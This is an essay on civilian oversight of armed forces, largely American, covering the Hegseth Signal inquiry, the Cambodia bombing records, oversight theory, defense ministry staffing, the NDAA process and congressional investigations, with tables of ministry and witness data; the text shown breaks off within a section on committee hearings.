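# Civilian oversight of armed forces: the institutions, their record, and what AI governance could borrow

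## What civilian oversight of the military is and how to judge it

Civilian oversight of the military means finding out what a country's armed forces and their civilian chiefs are doing, and correcting it. Democracies divide this work among defense ministries, legislative committees, auditors, inspectors general and ombudsmen, while courts, reporters and whistleblowers do much of it from outside. Oversight is hard mainly because the people being overseen usually hold the information that overseers need.

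A recent American inquiry ran into this problem. On March 15, 2025, about two hours before US forces began striking Houthi forces in Yemen, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth sent operational details from his personal phone to a group chat on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The chat had 19 members, including the editor of *The Atlantic*, whom the president's national security adviser had invited. After the magazine published its account, the two senior members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, one from each party, asked the Department of Defense's inspector general to investigate. The inspector general audits and investigates the department (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) from inside.

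According to the report of the Department of Defense Inspector General (2025), Hegseth declined an interview and sent a written statement. The department handed over only a partial copy of his messages because others had auto-deleted, so the investigators relied in part on the transcript that *The Atlantic* had posted. They did not answer one of the committee's six questions, which was how White House and intelligence agency policies compared, because their jurisdiction covers only the department. They found that some of what Hegseth sent matched an email that the military command for the region had classified as secret. But Hegseth had the authority to decide what needed classification, and he said he had used it. The investigators could establish only a narrower violation, that he had conducted official business on a personal phone and an unapproved app.

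The inspector general's office released the findings on December 4 (McBrien, 2025, *Pentagon Inspector General Releases Report on Hegseth's Signal Use*). The report made one recommendation, to the regional command, whose email had lacked classification marks on individual paragraphs. The command showed that it already trained its staff to mark paragraphs, and the inspector general closed the matter. A companion report recommended better training for senior officials.

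### Control and oversight

Civilian control means that the armed forces obey the lawful decisions of elected leaders and the officials they appoint. Oversight means checking what the armed forces do, or in the words of the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2014), the "review, monitoring, and supervision of the implementation of public policy". A country can have strong civilian control with little oversight. Ladwig and Mukherjee, in *Institutions of democratic control and oversight*, point out that China and Vietnam have civilian control without being democracies, and that India has firm civilian control but underdeveloped institutions for checking what its military does. In practice control and oversight overlap, because a ministry that gives orders also has to check whether the armed forces carry them out.

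The distinction matters because democracies face two dangers, and control deals with only one of them.

The first danger is that officers escape civilian direction. During the Vietnam War, the Air Force's inspector general found that General John Lavelle had ordered 28 missions (147 sorties) that broke the rules of engagement and led to false mission reports. According to *Examining the Lavelle Affair*, he lost his command, and the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 14–2 to keep him on the retired list at the lower rank of major general. Historians still dispute how far Washington had privately encouraged him. Most cases are less dramatic. The essay *America's Broken Civil-Military Relationship Imperils National Security* argues that senior US officers avoid open insubordination but filter the information civilians receive, narrow their options and slow down orders they dislike. On that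 view, civilian control is a matter of degree, and a president can have formal authority over a decision but little real influence on it.

The second danger is that civilian leaders misuse the force they command, as happened in the same war. For fourteen months President Nixon had B-52s bomb Cambodia in secret. American Heritage's *Not Frivolous, Mr. Chairman* counts 3,695 attacks. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shadow War in Cambodia*, crews took off for targets in South Vietnam and received new ones in flight; the official reports listed the original targets, and the records of the actual strikes were destroyed. The scheme came out in July 1973, when Hal Knight, a retired major, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he had helped falsify the records. Melvin Laird, the former secretary of defense, insisted for three weeks that he had never ordered any falsification.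 The committee then released a top-secret memorandum from November 1969 that showed he had approved it, TIME's *The World* reported.

The military remained under civilian control in the Cambodia case, since the officers did what the president wanted, including falsifying paperwork. The remedies for the two dangers also conflict, because stricter obedience to the president guards against another Lavelle but makes another Cambodia easier. Oversight therefore has to cover the civilian chiefs as well as the generals, and it meets the most resistance when it is applied to the civilians.

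Theorists of civil-military relations disagree about how closely civilians should supervise the armed forces. Samuel Huntington's "objective control" leaves military matters to professional officers, so civilians have little to oversee. Peter Feaver treats officers as agents who know more than the civilians they serve and therefore need monitoring.

### Who answers to whom

In the United States, military officers answer to a civilian secretary of defense, who answers to the president. The secretary's civilian staff turn the president's decisions into plans and budgets and check how the services carry them out. Congress is outside this chain of authority and is elected separately, with its own powers. The armed services committees of both chambers write the annual defense law, which authorizes programs, and the defense appropriations panels write the bills that fund them. All four committees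 call officers to testify, and the Senate confirms senior officers. The Government Accountability Office investigates programs for Congress, and auditors test the Pentagon's accounts every year. The inspector general reports to both the secretary and Congress. Fewer legislators oversee secret programs, as few as eight for some covert actions.

In a parliamentary system, officers answer to a defense minister whose government falls if it loses the confidence of the lower house. The majority that could dismiss the government usually wants to keep it, so oversight depends on lesser powers, even though the power of dismissal looks stronger than any Congress has. Ladwig and Mukherjee explain that in systems modelled on Britain's, members can put detailed questions that ministries must answer, and committees can call senior officers but only invite ministers. A public accounts committee reviews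 the state auditor's reports. Some parliaments, most famously Germany's, also have an ombudsman who takes complaints from service members. Countries leaving authoritarian rule have to build most of these institutions from scratch, sometimes with committees full of former officers.

Legislatures differ widely in their power over the military. One comparison that Ladwig and Mukherjee cite rates parliament's power over the use of force as very strong in Germany, Italy and Hungary and very weak in Britain, France, Cyprus and Greece. Another, of 15 democracies, found that only the United States and Germany met the ideal of an empowered legislature. Most of the others lacked both the powers and the will for serious oversight.

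### Patrols and alarms

Even an empowered legislature cannot look at everything. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways to handle this, police patrols and fire alarms. In police-patrol oversight, legislators and their staff routinely read documents, commission studies, visit sites and hold hearings, whether or not anyone has complained. In fire-alarm oversight, they act in response to complaints, leaks or press reports. This still requires preparation, because outsiders need access to information, standing to challenge agencies in court and some means of organizing before they can raise an alarm.

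McCubbins and Schwartz were answering the charge that Congress neglects oversight. As Magazinnik explains in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, they assume that both methods are available, that members of Congress seek credit and avoid blame because they want reelection, and that executive agencies act as agents of Congress. A patrol spends a member's time mostly on conduct that broke no rule or that no voter minds. An alarm brings only the cases that somebody cared about enough to complain, and the member who fixes one earns gratitude. The complainants also do most of the work of watching. A rational legislator therefore prefers alarms, and will not neglect them because they take little effort and bring rewards. An agency that expects an alarm may also behave better in advance. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that the bureaucracy is far more accountable than the shortage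 of patrols suggests.

Oversight that relies on outsiders to raise the alarm works quite well for some military matters. In 2007 reporters at *The Washington Post* exposed the neglect of wounded soldiers at the Army's Walter Reed hospital, and Congress acted on it. Patients, relatives and reporters could all see the building. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, contrasted this episode with intelligence, which he called "a black box" without the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon 2008), which quotes him, concludes that outside alarms are a poor basis for oversight where so few outsiders can raise them. The Cambodia bombing supports this conclusion. The people being bombed had no member of Congress to write to, the people who knew were under orders, and more than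 four years passed before Knight testified.

Patrols would have to make up for the weak alarms, but the incentives work against patrols too. Grossman and Simon observe that intelligence oversight mostly happens behind closed doors, so a member who does it diligently gets no public credit. Alarms are therefore weakest, and patrols least rewarding, where secrecy is greatest. This seems the most serious limit on the 1984 argument, and it follows from the argument's own assumption about reelection.

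The assumption that agencies act as agents of Congress is also doubtful. Magazinnik contrasts it with Rachel Potter's view that agencies adapt to the procedures imposed on them and often act first. The Signal inquiry is a small military example, since the man under investigation was also the department's highest authority on what counted as classified. It is also unclear whether legislators learn anything true from oversight. Lupia and McCubbins (1994) addressed this question in *Learning from Oversight*, taking a position between scholars who assumed that expert officials systematically mislead legislators and others who assumed that oversight was enough to prevent it.

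Real institutions mix the two methods. Routine audits are patrols, press exposure is an alarm, and a parliamentary question can be either. Ladwig and Mukherjee also report a proposed third type, "community policing", for countries such as Belgium and New Zealand where civilians and the military work in partnership. Brookings' *When Congress Checks Out* finds that congressional oversight of foreign policy has mostly relied on alarms and never had a golden age.

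### Six design questions

How an overseer is set up strongly affects whether a patrol finds anything and whether an alarm leads to action. The six questions below cover most of what matters about that setup. The foreign examples come from Ladwig and Mukherjee.

- Who appoints and removes the overseer? India's president appoints the state auditor on the advice of the prime minister, whose government's defense spending the auditor then examines.
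- Who pays? The US Congress funds large expert staffs of its own, while India's defense committee has to draw on parliament's general support staff.
- What may it see? Belgium gives legislators access to classified information; Russia's military has often denied the state comptroller even rudimentary information.
- Who can stop it? US law lets the secretary of defense halt certain inspector general inquiries on national security grounds.
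- Who gets its findings? India's auditor reports to parliament, but since 2017 the government has kept the defense reports offline, arguing that they could help hostile neighbors.
- What must follow from them? India's government has three months to adopt a defense committee recommendation or explain why not, and it remains free to refuse.

In the Signal case, the weak points were access and consequences. Although the office could publish an unwelcome finding about its own secretary, it was unable to recover the deleted messages, and little happened as a result of its findings.

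### Four measures of success

The obvious measure of an overseer is whether it detects misconduct, preferably before the press does. The inspector general only confirmed and refined what a magazine had already published about the Signal messages. Another measure is whether misconduct is corrected, meaning that the practice stops, those harmed get redress and those responsible are held to account. An overseer can also shape policy by changing a law, a budget or a plan, even when there is no misconduct. The last measure is whether it survives a hostile leader and keeps working when the people it oversees want to abolish it, cut its funding or staff it with friends. Decades of quiet operation are weak evidence of this, because they may only mean that nobody has tried to weaken it.

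The share of a committee's recommendations that a ministry accepts is an imperfect measure of the committee's influence. By Ladwig and Mukherjee's count, India's defense committee made 2,718 recommendations between 1999 and 2019, and the ministry accepted 66.6 percent of them, compared with a long-term average of 55 percent across all ministries. The higher rate suggests influence, but a committee can raise its rate by recommending what the ministry already plans to do, and the count gives a change of form the same weight as a change of strategy. In another 23 percent of cases, the committee rejected the ministry's reasons for refusing, but the refusal stood.

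How well oversight detects misconduct is harder still to measure, because the misconduct it deters leaves no trace. Suppose a military commits 100 violations a year and a weak inspector catches one in ten, for a tally of 10. If the inspector then gets enough staff to catch half, and the greater risk of exposure cuts violations to 20, the tally is still 10, though the military is behaving far better. Buechel and Muehlheusser make the general point in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*: when outsiders see only detections, and not the effort behind them or the true amount of misbehavior, very different situations can produce identical figures. A fall in reported cases may mean that people are behaving better or that they have stopped reporting.

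One way around this is to check whether the same offense happens again. In a law review article on Congress and the administrative state, Brian Feinstein compiled more than 14,000 "infractions" by US agencies, meaning actions that could have been the subject of a hearing. Those that did draw hearings were 18.5 percent less likely to recur. This is about the best quantitative evidence that oversight changes conduct, but it covers the whole federal government, not just the military. Feinstein also found that committees tend to hold hearings where their threat of new legislation is credible, so some of those agencies might have changed their conduct without a hearing.

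## Defense ministries run by civilians

A defense ministry is the department through which a government runs its armed forces. Committees, auditors and inspectors usually examine a military decision from outside, often after it has taken effect. The ministry's civilian staff see it while officers are still drafting it, when changes are easy to make. Such ministries are fairly new. *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control*, the introduction to a set of journal articles on the subject, dates them to 1947 in the United States and India, 1948 in France, 1964 in Britain and 1999 in Brazil. It also discusses ministers' reliance on the armed forces for information, which scholars call the "expert problem".

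### How a decision passes through the Pentagon

The U.S. Code's *Secretary of Defense* section requires the secretary to issue a defense strategy every four years and written planning guidance every February. The guidance covers the size and shape of the forces and the budget the services may assume. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior officer, advises the secretary on the guidance, but the under secretary for policy, a civilian, develops the text. Civilians can therefore intervene before the services propose anything. For example, if the Air Force wants more fighter squadrons than the secretary thinks the country needs, civilians can write guidance that assumes fewer.

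*Civilian Workforce* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the next steps. The Air Force draws up a five-year program and sends it to the secretary's office. There the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, which has already issued the spending guidance, reviews and adjusts the program. Its analysts can ask which war the extra squadrons are for, or whether missiles would do the same job for less. If they convince the secretary, he or she removes the squadrons from the department's consolidated plan and from the budget request to Congress. Planning, programming and budgeting together take about two and a half years, so there are several chances to raise objections and for the Air Force to reopen the question.

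War plans start with guidance that the secretary issues every two years with the president's approval. It sets the policy goals, the assumptions about allies and the forces available. The chairman turns it into instructions for the regional commanders, whose staffs write the plans. The civilian policy office then reviews the plans for the secretary, who can send them back. A reviewer might object that a plan relies on bases an ally could refuse to lend, or that it escalates faster than the president would want. Policy reviewers are probably in a weaker position than the budget analysts, who can compare squadrons with missiles in dollars. The reviewers have to judge a finished plan with few independent means of testing whether a smaller force would succeed.

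Neither office commands any troops. Both work by persuading the secretary, and a secretary who ignores them leaves them with very little.

Civilian control through the budget dates from 1961, when Robert McNamara became U.S. secretary of defense. Earlier secretaries had mostly divided the money among the services and let each decide how to spend its share. McNamara and his comptroller, Charles Hitch, grouped spending by mission instead, so that the Air Force's nuclear missiles and the Navy's appeared side by side, with their costs projected over several years. Civilian analysts under Alain Enthoven then compared the alternatives. This let a civilian ask what another hundred missiles would add without claiming to know how to fight a war. Officers complained that the analysts favored whatever they could count, and McNamara's conduct of the Vietnam War lent the complaint some support. The Pentagon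 still uses a version of the budgeting system despite that criticism.

Civilians also influence officers' careers. A Department of Defense primer lists selecting senior officers and approving promotions among the president's powers over the military, and the secretary advises on those choices. A general who keeps resubmitting requests for squadrons that the secretary has rejected has to consider how this could affect their next appointment. But officers who fear for their careers may tell civilians what they want to hear, which makes the expert problem worse.

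### The waiting period for retired officers

Civilians exercise all these controls through the secretary of defense, so US law restricts who may hold the job. The restriction dates from the National Security Act of 1947, which required a ten-year wait after active duty, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Restrictions on the Position of Secretary of Defense* (2017). Congress cut the wait to seven years in 2008 and later extended the requirement to other senior civilian posts in the department, as a witness told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021).

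Under the current U.S. Code, a former officer below the rank of brigadier general, or the naval equivalent, must wait seven years after leaving active duty before becoming secretary of defense. A former general or admiral must wait ten. The rule covers only commissioned officers of the regular forces, so it does not apply to people who served only in the reserves or the National Guard.

Congress can waive the rule by passing a law for one person, and it has done so three times:

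- George Marshall, in September 1950. President Truman made a special request for him during the Korean War, the Congressional Research Service (2016) notes.
- James Mattis, in 2017. He had retired from the Marine Corps in 2013. Congress had already created a fast-track Senate procedure for the waiver before Donald Trump took office.
- Lloyd Austin, in January 2021. He had retired from the Army in 2016. The House approved his waiver by 326 to 78 and the Senate by 69 to 27, according to Axios' *Congress grants waiver for retired Gen. Lloyd Austin to lead Pentagon* (2021).

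Supporters of the waivers based their case on the individual nominee. In the House debate on Austin, Representative Adam Smith called civilian control "enormously important" and said members should first ask whether the nominee understood it and was committed to it (Congressional Record, 2021). Austin had told senators that a cabinet post required a different perspective from a career in uniform.

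Opponents of Austin's waiver worried that such exceptions were becoming a pattern. One senator, who had voted for Mattis's waiver as a one-time exception, said in the Congressional Record that a second waiver looked like "the start of an unwelcome trend". The senator thought President Biden had not justified another exception so soon, but did not think Austin himself endangered civilian control. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that several other lawmakers had changed their minds before approving the waiver.

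The Congressional Research Service found that few observers, if any, expected Mattis to weaken the military's subordination to civilians, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Civilian Control of the Military, and More from CRS* (2017). Hardly anybody in these debates feared a coup, and the better argument for the waiting period concerns officers' judgment. Pion-Berlin, Acácio and Ivey (2019), in *Democratically consolidated, externally threatened, and NATO aligned*, give two reasons to worry about serving or retired officers at the top of a ministry. Some may remain loyal to the institution that trained them, and even those who do not may think so much alike after decades in one hierarchy that they fail to consider other views.

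The rule has been a weak barrier, because Congress granted two waivers in four years. But it makes a president defend the choice before the House, which otherwise has no vote on cabinet appointments. Congress has since restored the longer, ten-year wait for generals and admirals.

### Who holds the posts in eight ministries

Pion-Berlin and colleagues also tested how far civilians run defense ministries in practice. They chose five democracies where existing theory predicts strong civilian control. Israel, India and Taiwan face serious external threats, which should unite officers behind the government and push civilians to learn about defense. Spain and Poland belong to NATO, which asks its members for democratic control of their forces. They compared these five with the United States, Britain and France, which scholars usually treat as models.

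The researchers recorded the backgrounds of each ministry's leaders, mostly as of 2018, and counted retired officers as military. They excluded posts that only an officer can fill, such as chief of staff. They then scored each ministry on six yes-or-no indicators, partly using country specialists' answers to emailed questions. The indicators were whether the ministry sits in a single chain of command, has a civilian minister, has mostly civilian leaders, and does defense planning, and whether its civilians give the military strategic guidance and have enough education in defense.

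| Country | Civilians in the leading posts open to them | Indicators met, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 29.2% | 1 |
| India | 89.5% | 3 |
| Taiwan | 29.4% | 2 |
| Spain | 50.0% | 3 |
| Poland | 67.9% | 1 |
| United States | 66.7% | 5 |
| Britain | 100% | 6 |
| France | 90.5% | 6 |

The United States missed one indicator because James Mattis, a retired general, was defense secretary at the time. None of the five test countries met the indicators for strategic guidance or education. In Israel, the armed forces do nearly all the planning and present their plans to the cabinet themselves. Israel has many civilian experts, but they work outside the ministry. Of 39 senior directors and researchers at a leading security institute in Tel Aviv, only five had ever had a connection with the ministry, and all five were former high-ranking officers. In Poland, civilians handle "non-military planning",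 a term that one specialist who had spent time in that directorate could not explain. The armed forces often deny these civilians the data they would need for real planning.

The share of posts held by civilians is a poor guide to their influence. By that measure, India's ministry is more civilian than the Pentagon, and Poland's is about equal to the Pentagon, although Polish experts say that many of the listed civilians are retired officers. India passes all three tests of formal position (chain of command, minister, leadership) but fails all three tests of substance. Its civilian officials come from general services whose entrance examinations cover English, mathematics and general knowledge. *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control* quotes the scholar Anit Mukherjee, who describes the resulting military as "under strong, but uninformed bureaucratic control". India responded by creating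 a department inside the ministry and staffing it entirely with officers. In the three model countries, by contrast, a little over 60 percent of the leading civilians worked on strategy, plans or policy rather than on personnel or finance.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues attribute the pattern to the fact that civilians know less about defense than officers do. A government under threat cannot wait for civilians to learn, so it gives ministry posts to officers, who gain more experience and become harder to replace. NATO adds to the problem because it presses new members hard on military readiness but makes only vague demands about civilian control, with no penalty for ignoring them. They argue that the United States avoided this by investing early in civilian experts on nuclear war. They present their explanation as a lead for further research, and it may partly reverse cause and effect. The Polish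 case suggests that officers who already dominate a ministry can keep its civilians ignorant.

Alves Pimenta (2023), in *How Do We Watch the Watchers?*, offers a reason why informed civilians matter by treating the ministry's civilians as a second agent with interests of their own. Feaver, who sees officers as agents to be monitored, counts these civilians as an extension of the political leader. A minister who hears only from the generals cannot tell whether they have padded an estimate. An independent staff gives the minister a second estimate to compare with theirs.

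From archives and interviews, Alves Pimenta concludes that Brazil in effect has only one agent, because its civilian staff lack the independence to challenge the officers who dominate the ministry. Policy may therefore favor the military. France and the United States have a better balance. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of civilian staff, because it covers only three countries, whose ministries differ in age, money and history. In France, civilians run strategy and international relations while officers keep operational planning. *The fulcrum of democratic civilian control* reports that even with this better balance, French officers resent their exclusion from strategy.

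Even in the United States, civilians may have less influence than their share of senior posts suggests. They held two-thirds of the posts open to them in the 2018 ministry headcount, but in November of that year the National Defense Strategy Commission, a bipartisan panel created by Congress, warned in its review of the Pentagon's strategy that civilian voices were relatively muted on central questions of defense policy. The commission was particularly concerned about decisions on which regions should get scarce forces, which it considered political choices for civilians to make.

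### The 2025 cuts

GAO counted 793,155 civilian employees at the department on January 1, 2025, and 714,780 a year later, a fall of 78,375, or 9.9 percent. The department had aimed for a cut of 5 to 8 percent. About 46,000 people left under two programs that paid them to stay home until an agreed resignation date, and more than 6,600 took early retirement. Because of a hiring freeze, the department also hired about 59,000 fewer people than in a normal year.

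The department said it was cutting overhead to concentrate on fighting, and Secretary Hegseth said the cuts would streamline operations, strengthen readiness and put critical missions first. Noury, a reporter for *Military Times*, also quotes him as aiming to make the government "more efficient and responsive". GAO found some support for this. Officials in eight of the 12 parts of the department it examined reported measurable benefits, such as better organization. But officials in nine reported problems, including strained capacity and lost institutional knowledge, and some said it was too early to judge.

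The law requires the secretary to analyze the effects on seven things, including workload, readiness and lethality, before reducing planned civilian staffing. The department accepted that this applied to the resignation programs, but not to the freeze or the firing of probationary staff. GAO found that the analysis was patchy. The secretary had ordered that exemptions be rare, so the agency that audits defense contractors did not request one for its auditors because they made up too much of its workforce. The Army found about 550 employees on its list of resignations who said they had never applied. Officials told GAO that some replies with questions, and even automatic out-of-office messages, may have counted as applications.

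The problem predated Hegseth. GAO also looked at 14 parts of the department that had planned smaller cuts between 2023 and 2025. Eleven said they had done the required analysis, but only one, the Missile Defense Agency, could document its work on all seven points. Personnel officials admitted that the secretary's office could not tell whether anyone was complying.

In May 2026, GAO mainly criticized the department for having no plan to learn from what it had done. Its only recommendation was that the department collect and share the lessons, and the department agreed. Defense One's *Ready, fire, aim* (2026) noted that officials gave no sign of acting on it. Congress had already gone further in the 2026 defense law, which requires guidance on the analysis and extends the requirement to do one to any cut of 50 or more employees outside the normal budget process.

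It is hard to say how much this weakened civilian oversight. Most of the department's civilians repair ships, treat patients, keep accounts or run supply depots, and nearly four-fifths of them work for the military services and the National Guard. GAO did not report how many of those who left had reviewed war plans or service budgets. A 10 percent cut could leave the small group who do that work intact or ruin it, and without the missing assessment neither Congress nor the secretary can easily tell which happened.

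### Iraq and the quality of civilian advice

Advocates of strong civilian staff usually assume that such staff improve decisions, and some history supports this. Alves Pimenta cites Barry Posen's 1984 work on military doctrine, which found that civilians tend to intervene after military failures and push for innovation, using ideas from inside the services because they lack the expertise themselves.

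The Pentagon's policy office before the Iraq war is a harder case. In 2002, staff under Douglas Feith, the under secretary for policy, reviewed intelligence reports and used them to argue that Iraq and al-Qaeda had a close, cooperative relationship. They briefed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, the director of the CIA and senior White House staff. Their evidence included a supposed meeting in Prague between one of the September 11 hijackers and an Iraqi intelligence officer, though the intelligence agencies doubted the meeting had happened. The 9/11 Commission later found no evidence of a collaborative operational relationship between Iraq and al-Qaeda.

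By the usual measures this was a strong civilian staff, with access to secrets, a secretary who listened and the confidence to challenge professionals. In February 2007 the department's inspector general concluded that its work had been legal and authorized but inappropriate, because the staff had produced what amounted to intelligence assessments without clearly showing where they departed from the agencies' consensus. Feith rejected the criticism, arguing that his superiors had asked for the work and that policy officials should question intelligence rather than defer to it.

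Feith had a point about questioning intelligence, since the agencies were badly wrong about Iraq's weapons. But the argument for a second agent depends on the leader being able to compare the two accounts, and a briefing that blurs the disagreement prevents this. The staff could have told the White House which of their claims the intelligence agencies disputed without losing any independence. The inspector general made the omission public nearly four years after the invasion.

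## Armed services committees and the annual defense law

The Senate and House Armed Services Committees do much of Congress's routine oversight of the Pentagon. Their main tool is the annual defense law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so members expect it to become law and attach changes to it that would fail as separate bills. The yearly cycle also gives defense officials a reason to cooperate with the committees' questions, because the committees will soon write rules that the officials must follow.

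### From request to signature

The cycle starts with the president's budget request, which is due on the first Monday in February and often comes late. Through the spring, the secretary of defense, the service chiefs and the regional commanders testify about what they want and why. These hearings are what McCubbins and Schwartz call "police patrol" oversight.

Each committee then writes its bill in a session called a markup, where members propose amendments and vote on them. The House committee does this in public, and its 2026 debate lasted 14 hours, according to the Washington Examiner's *House Armed Services Committee advances $1.15 trillion NDAA after 14 hour debate* (2026). The Senate committee does most of it in private, which makes bargaining easier but hides who asked for what. Each committee also publishes a report explaining its bill. Instructions in the report do not bind the department,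 but officials usually follow them to avoid annoying the members who will write next year's law.

On the House floor, the majority's leaders largely decide which amendments come to a vote. In the Senate it takes 60 votes to end debate, so a united minority of 41 can stop the bill. The two chambers must then agree on one text. A formal conference committee used to do this, but now the chairs and senior minority members of the two armed services committees, known as the Big Four, usually negotiate the text. Both chambers vote on the compromise without amending it. The president can veto the bill. Donald Trump did so in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

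### How the committees get answers

Every NDAA requires hundreds of reports and briefings. The reports make officials commit to answers in writing, but many arrive late, and the committees' staff cannot study them all closely.

When officials ignore such demands, Congress can withhold money until they comply. The fiscal 2026 act withheld a quarter of the travel budget for Secretary Hegseth's office until the department gave the committees several overdue reports and unedited video of its strikes on boats it said were carrying drugs. The penalty did not affect money for the troops, so members could vote for it at little political risk.

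The committees can also subpoena documents and witnesses. They seldom subpoena the Pentagon, partly because they can usually get what they want by asking, and partly because an administration that defies a subpoena can drag out the dispute in court for longer than a two-year Congress lasts.

The Senate also has power over individuals, because it confirms senior civilians and officers. Former defense secretary Robert Gates wrote that every senior officer has to promise during confirmation to give Congress a candid professional opinion. *Called to Testify* (Blankshain, Milonopoulos and Reveron, 2025) quotes him and describes a famous example of an officer's candor. In February 2003, the Army's chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, testified that securing Iraq after an invasion could take "several hundred thousand troops", but the administration invaded with the much smaller force that Donald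 Rumsfeld had planned.

A single senator can use confirmations for purposes other than military oversight. In 2023, Tommy Tuberville blocked hundreds of military promotions to pressure the Biden administration to change its abortion policy. Saideman, Lagassé and Auerswald note in *Legislative Oversight Over the Armed Forces Is Overrated* that he was not trying to correct any misbehavior by the military.

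Committee members may not absorb the information they receive. After four American soldiers died in Niger in 2017, members of the defense committees admitted that they had not known US troops were there. Yet staff and at least some members had reportedly received briefings on the mission (Guenov and Ross, *At a Crossroads, Part I*, 2018).

### Two reforms and how long they took

In February 1982, General David Jones, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the House Armed Services Committee that the system he led did not work. The chiefs gave advice by consensus, which let each service veto whatever it disliked, and commanders in the field had weak authority over the units the services lent them. The failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980 had exposed the problem, and so did the invasion of Grenada in 1983, when Army and Navy units struggled to talk to each other.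 The House passed reform bills, but the services opposed reorganization, as did Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and John Tower, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee.

Barry Goldwater, also a Republican, succeeded Tower in 1985 and worked with Sam Nunn, the committee's senior Democrat. Their staff wrote a 645-page study of the department's failings. The Senate passed the resulting bill 95–0, and President Reagan signed the Goldwater-Nichols Act on October 1, 1986, more than four and a half years after Jones testified. The act made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the president's principal military adviser and gave the combatant commanders, who run operations in each region, clear authority over their forces. It also normally required officers to serve in a joint post before promotion to general or admiral.

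The effect is visible in the House committee's hearings, where Blankshain and colleagues count four appearances by combatant commanders in 1985–86 and 27 in 2009–10. Critics have since argued that the act went too far because a secretary finds it harder to contradict one powerful chairman than a divided group of chiefs.

Removing sexual-assault prosecutions from commanders' control took about twice as long. Under the old system, a senior officer in the accused person's chain of command decided whether a case went to trial. In May 2013, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed giving that decision to independent military prosecutors. The service chiefs testified against the proposal, arguing that commanders needed that power to maintain discipline. Carl Levin, the Democrat who chaired the Senate committee, agreed with the chiefs, and the committee voted 17–9 to replace her proposal with his. In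 March 2014, she won 55 votes on the Senate floor, five short of the 60 she needed.

Congress settled for smaller changes, such as ending commanders' power to overturn convictions for serious crimes. Opinion shifted after the killing of a soldier at Fort Hood in 2020, and in 2021 a commission appointed by Secretary Austin recommended the larger change. The fiscal 2022 act, which became law that December, gave specialized prosecutors the decision whether to prosecute sexual assault, murder and several other crimes. They took over in December 2023, more than ten years after Gillibrand's first bill. The Senate committee had approved a broader version that covered most serious crimes, but the Big Four dropped it from the final text.

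The officers whose power was at stake in the second case were also among the committee's most trusted witnesses. A committee that works closely with the military learns a lot about it but can also come to share the military's view of a problem. Goldwater and Nunn overcame this by building up a staff that could argue with the Pentagon in detail. Gillibrand had to wait until events and the secretary's commission changed her colleagues' minds.

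### Two investigations

The Truman Committee is the usual model for a congressional investigation of the military. Harry Truman, then a little-known senator from Missouri, toured army camps by car in early 1941 and came back with reports of waste. In March the Senate gave him a special committee with a budget of $15,000. Its members visited camps and factories and followed up letters from workers and the public. They showed that a Curtiss-Wright plant in Ohio had supplied the Army with defective aircraft engines that inspectors had approved. The committee held more than 400 hearings before it closed in 1948. Estimates of its savings run to $10 billion or $15 billion, though nobody can know what the government would otherwise have spent.

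Truman was a Democrat investigating a Democratic administration in wartime. He kept his committee's reports unanimous so that neither party could dismiss them, and he stayed out of strategy because a Civil War committee had done harm by second-guessing generals. This restraint also limited the committee's oversight. In 1943 the secretary of war asked him to leave alone a large secret project, which was the development of the atomic bomb, and he did.

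Sixty years later, the Senate Armed Services Committee helped stop a corrupt contract that congressional appropriators had made possible. In late 2001, the appropriators inserted a provision that let the Air Force lease 100 refueling tankers from Boeing, in a deal worth more than $20 billion. The armed services committees had held no hearing on it. But the Air Force needed all four defense committees to approve the lease, and in 2003 the Senate Armed Services Committee, under the Republican John Warner, refused. Congressional analysts found that leasing would cost more than buying. Warner's committee held out for a compromise in which the Air Force would lease 20 aircraft and buy the other 80.

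Meanwhile John McCain, a member of Warner's committee who also chaired the Commerce Committee, obtained thousands of pages of Boeing's documents. In one email, Boeing staff wrote that Darleen Druyun, the Air Force official handling the negotiations, had told them how their price compared with Airbus's. Druyun later took a job at Boeing. In November 2003 the company dismissed her and its chief financial officer because its lawyers found that the two had discussed the job while she was still handling Boeing's contracts. Both went to prison, and Congress barred the lease in October 2004.

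The senators did not uncover the job talks, so they deserve only part of the credit for catching the crime. But they delayed the lease by refusing to approve it, and the Air Force would probably otherwise have signed it before the corruption came out.

### Fewer hearings, much the same witnesses

Investigations like these depend on committees that meet often and ask hard questions. For her book *Watchdogs on the Hill* (2015), the political scientist Linda Fowler studied hearings of the Senate's Armed Services and Foreign Relations Committees from the late 1940s onward. She found that the committees held noticeably fewer hearings, both public and closed, after the mid-1990s, and that they scrutinized the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan less than they had earlier major wars. Fowler blames senators' waning interest in committee work and the leanings of those who choose these committees. She also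 finds that members tend to shield presidents, particularly Republicans, from public inquiry.

Blankshain and colleagues asked a different question: whom does a committee choose to hear? They classified more than 6,500 witness appearances before the House Armed Services Committee in 11 two-year Congresses between 1975 and 2016. Six of the 11 give a fair picture:

| Years | House majority | President's party | Witnesses | Government civilians | Military officers | Outsiders |
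|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | Democratic | Republican | 655 | 24% | 55% | 20% |
| 1985–86 | Democratic | Republican | 833 | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| 1995–96 | Republican | Democratic | 598 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 2003–04 | Republican | Republican | 596 | 33% | 47% | 19% |
| 2009–10 | Democratic | Democratic | 664 | 40% | 38% | 22% |
| 2015–16 | Republican | Democratic | 520 | 38% | 38% | 23% |

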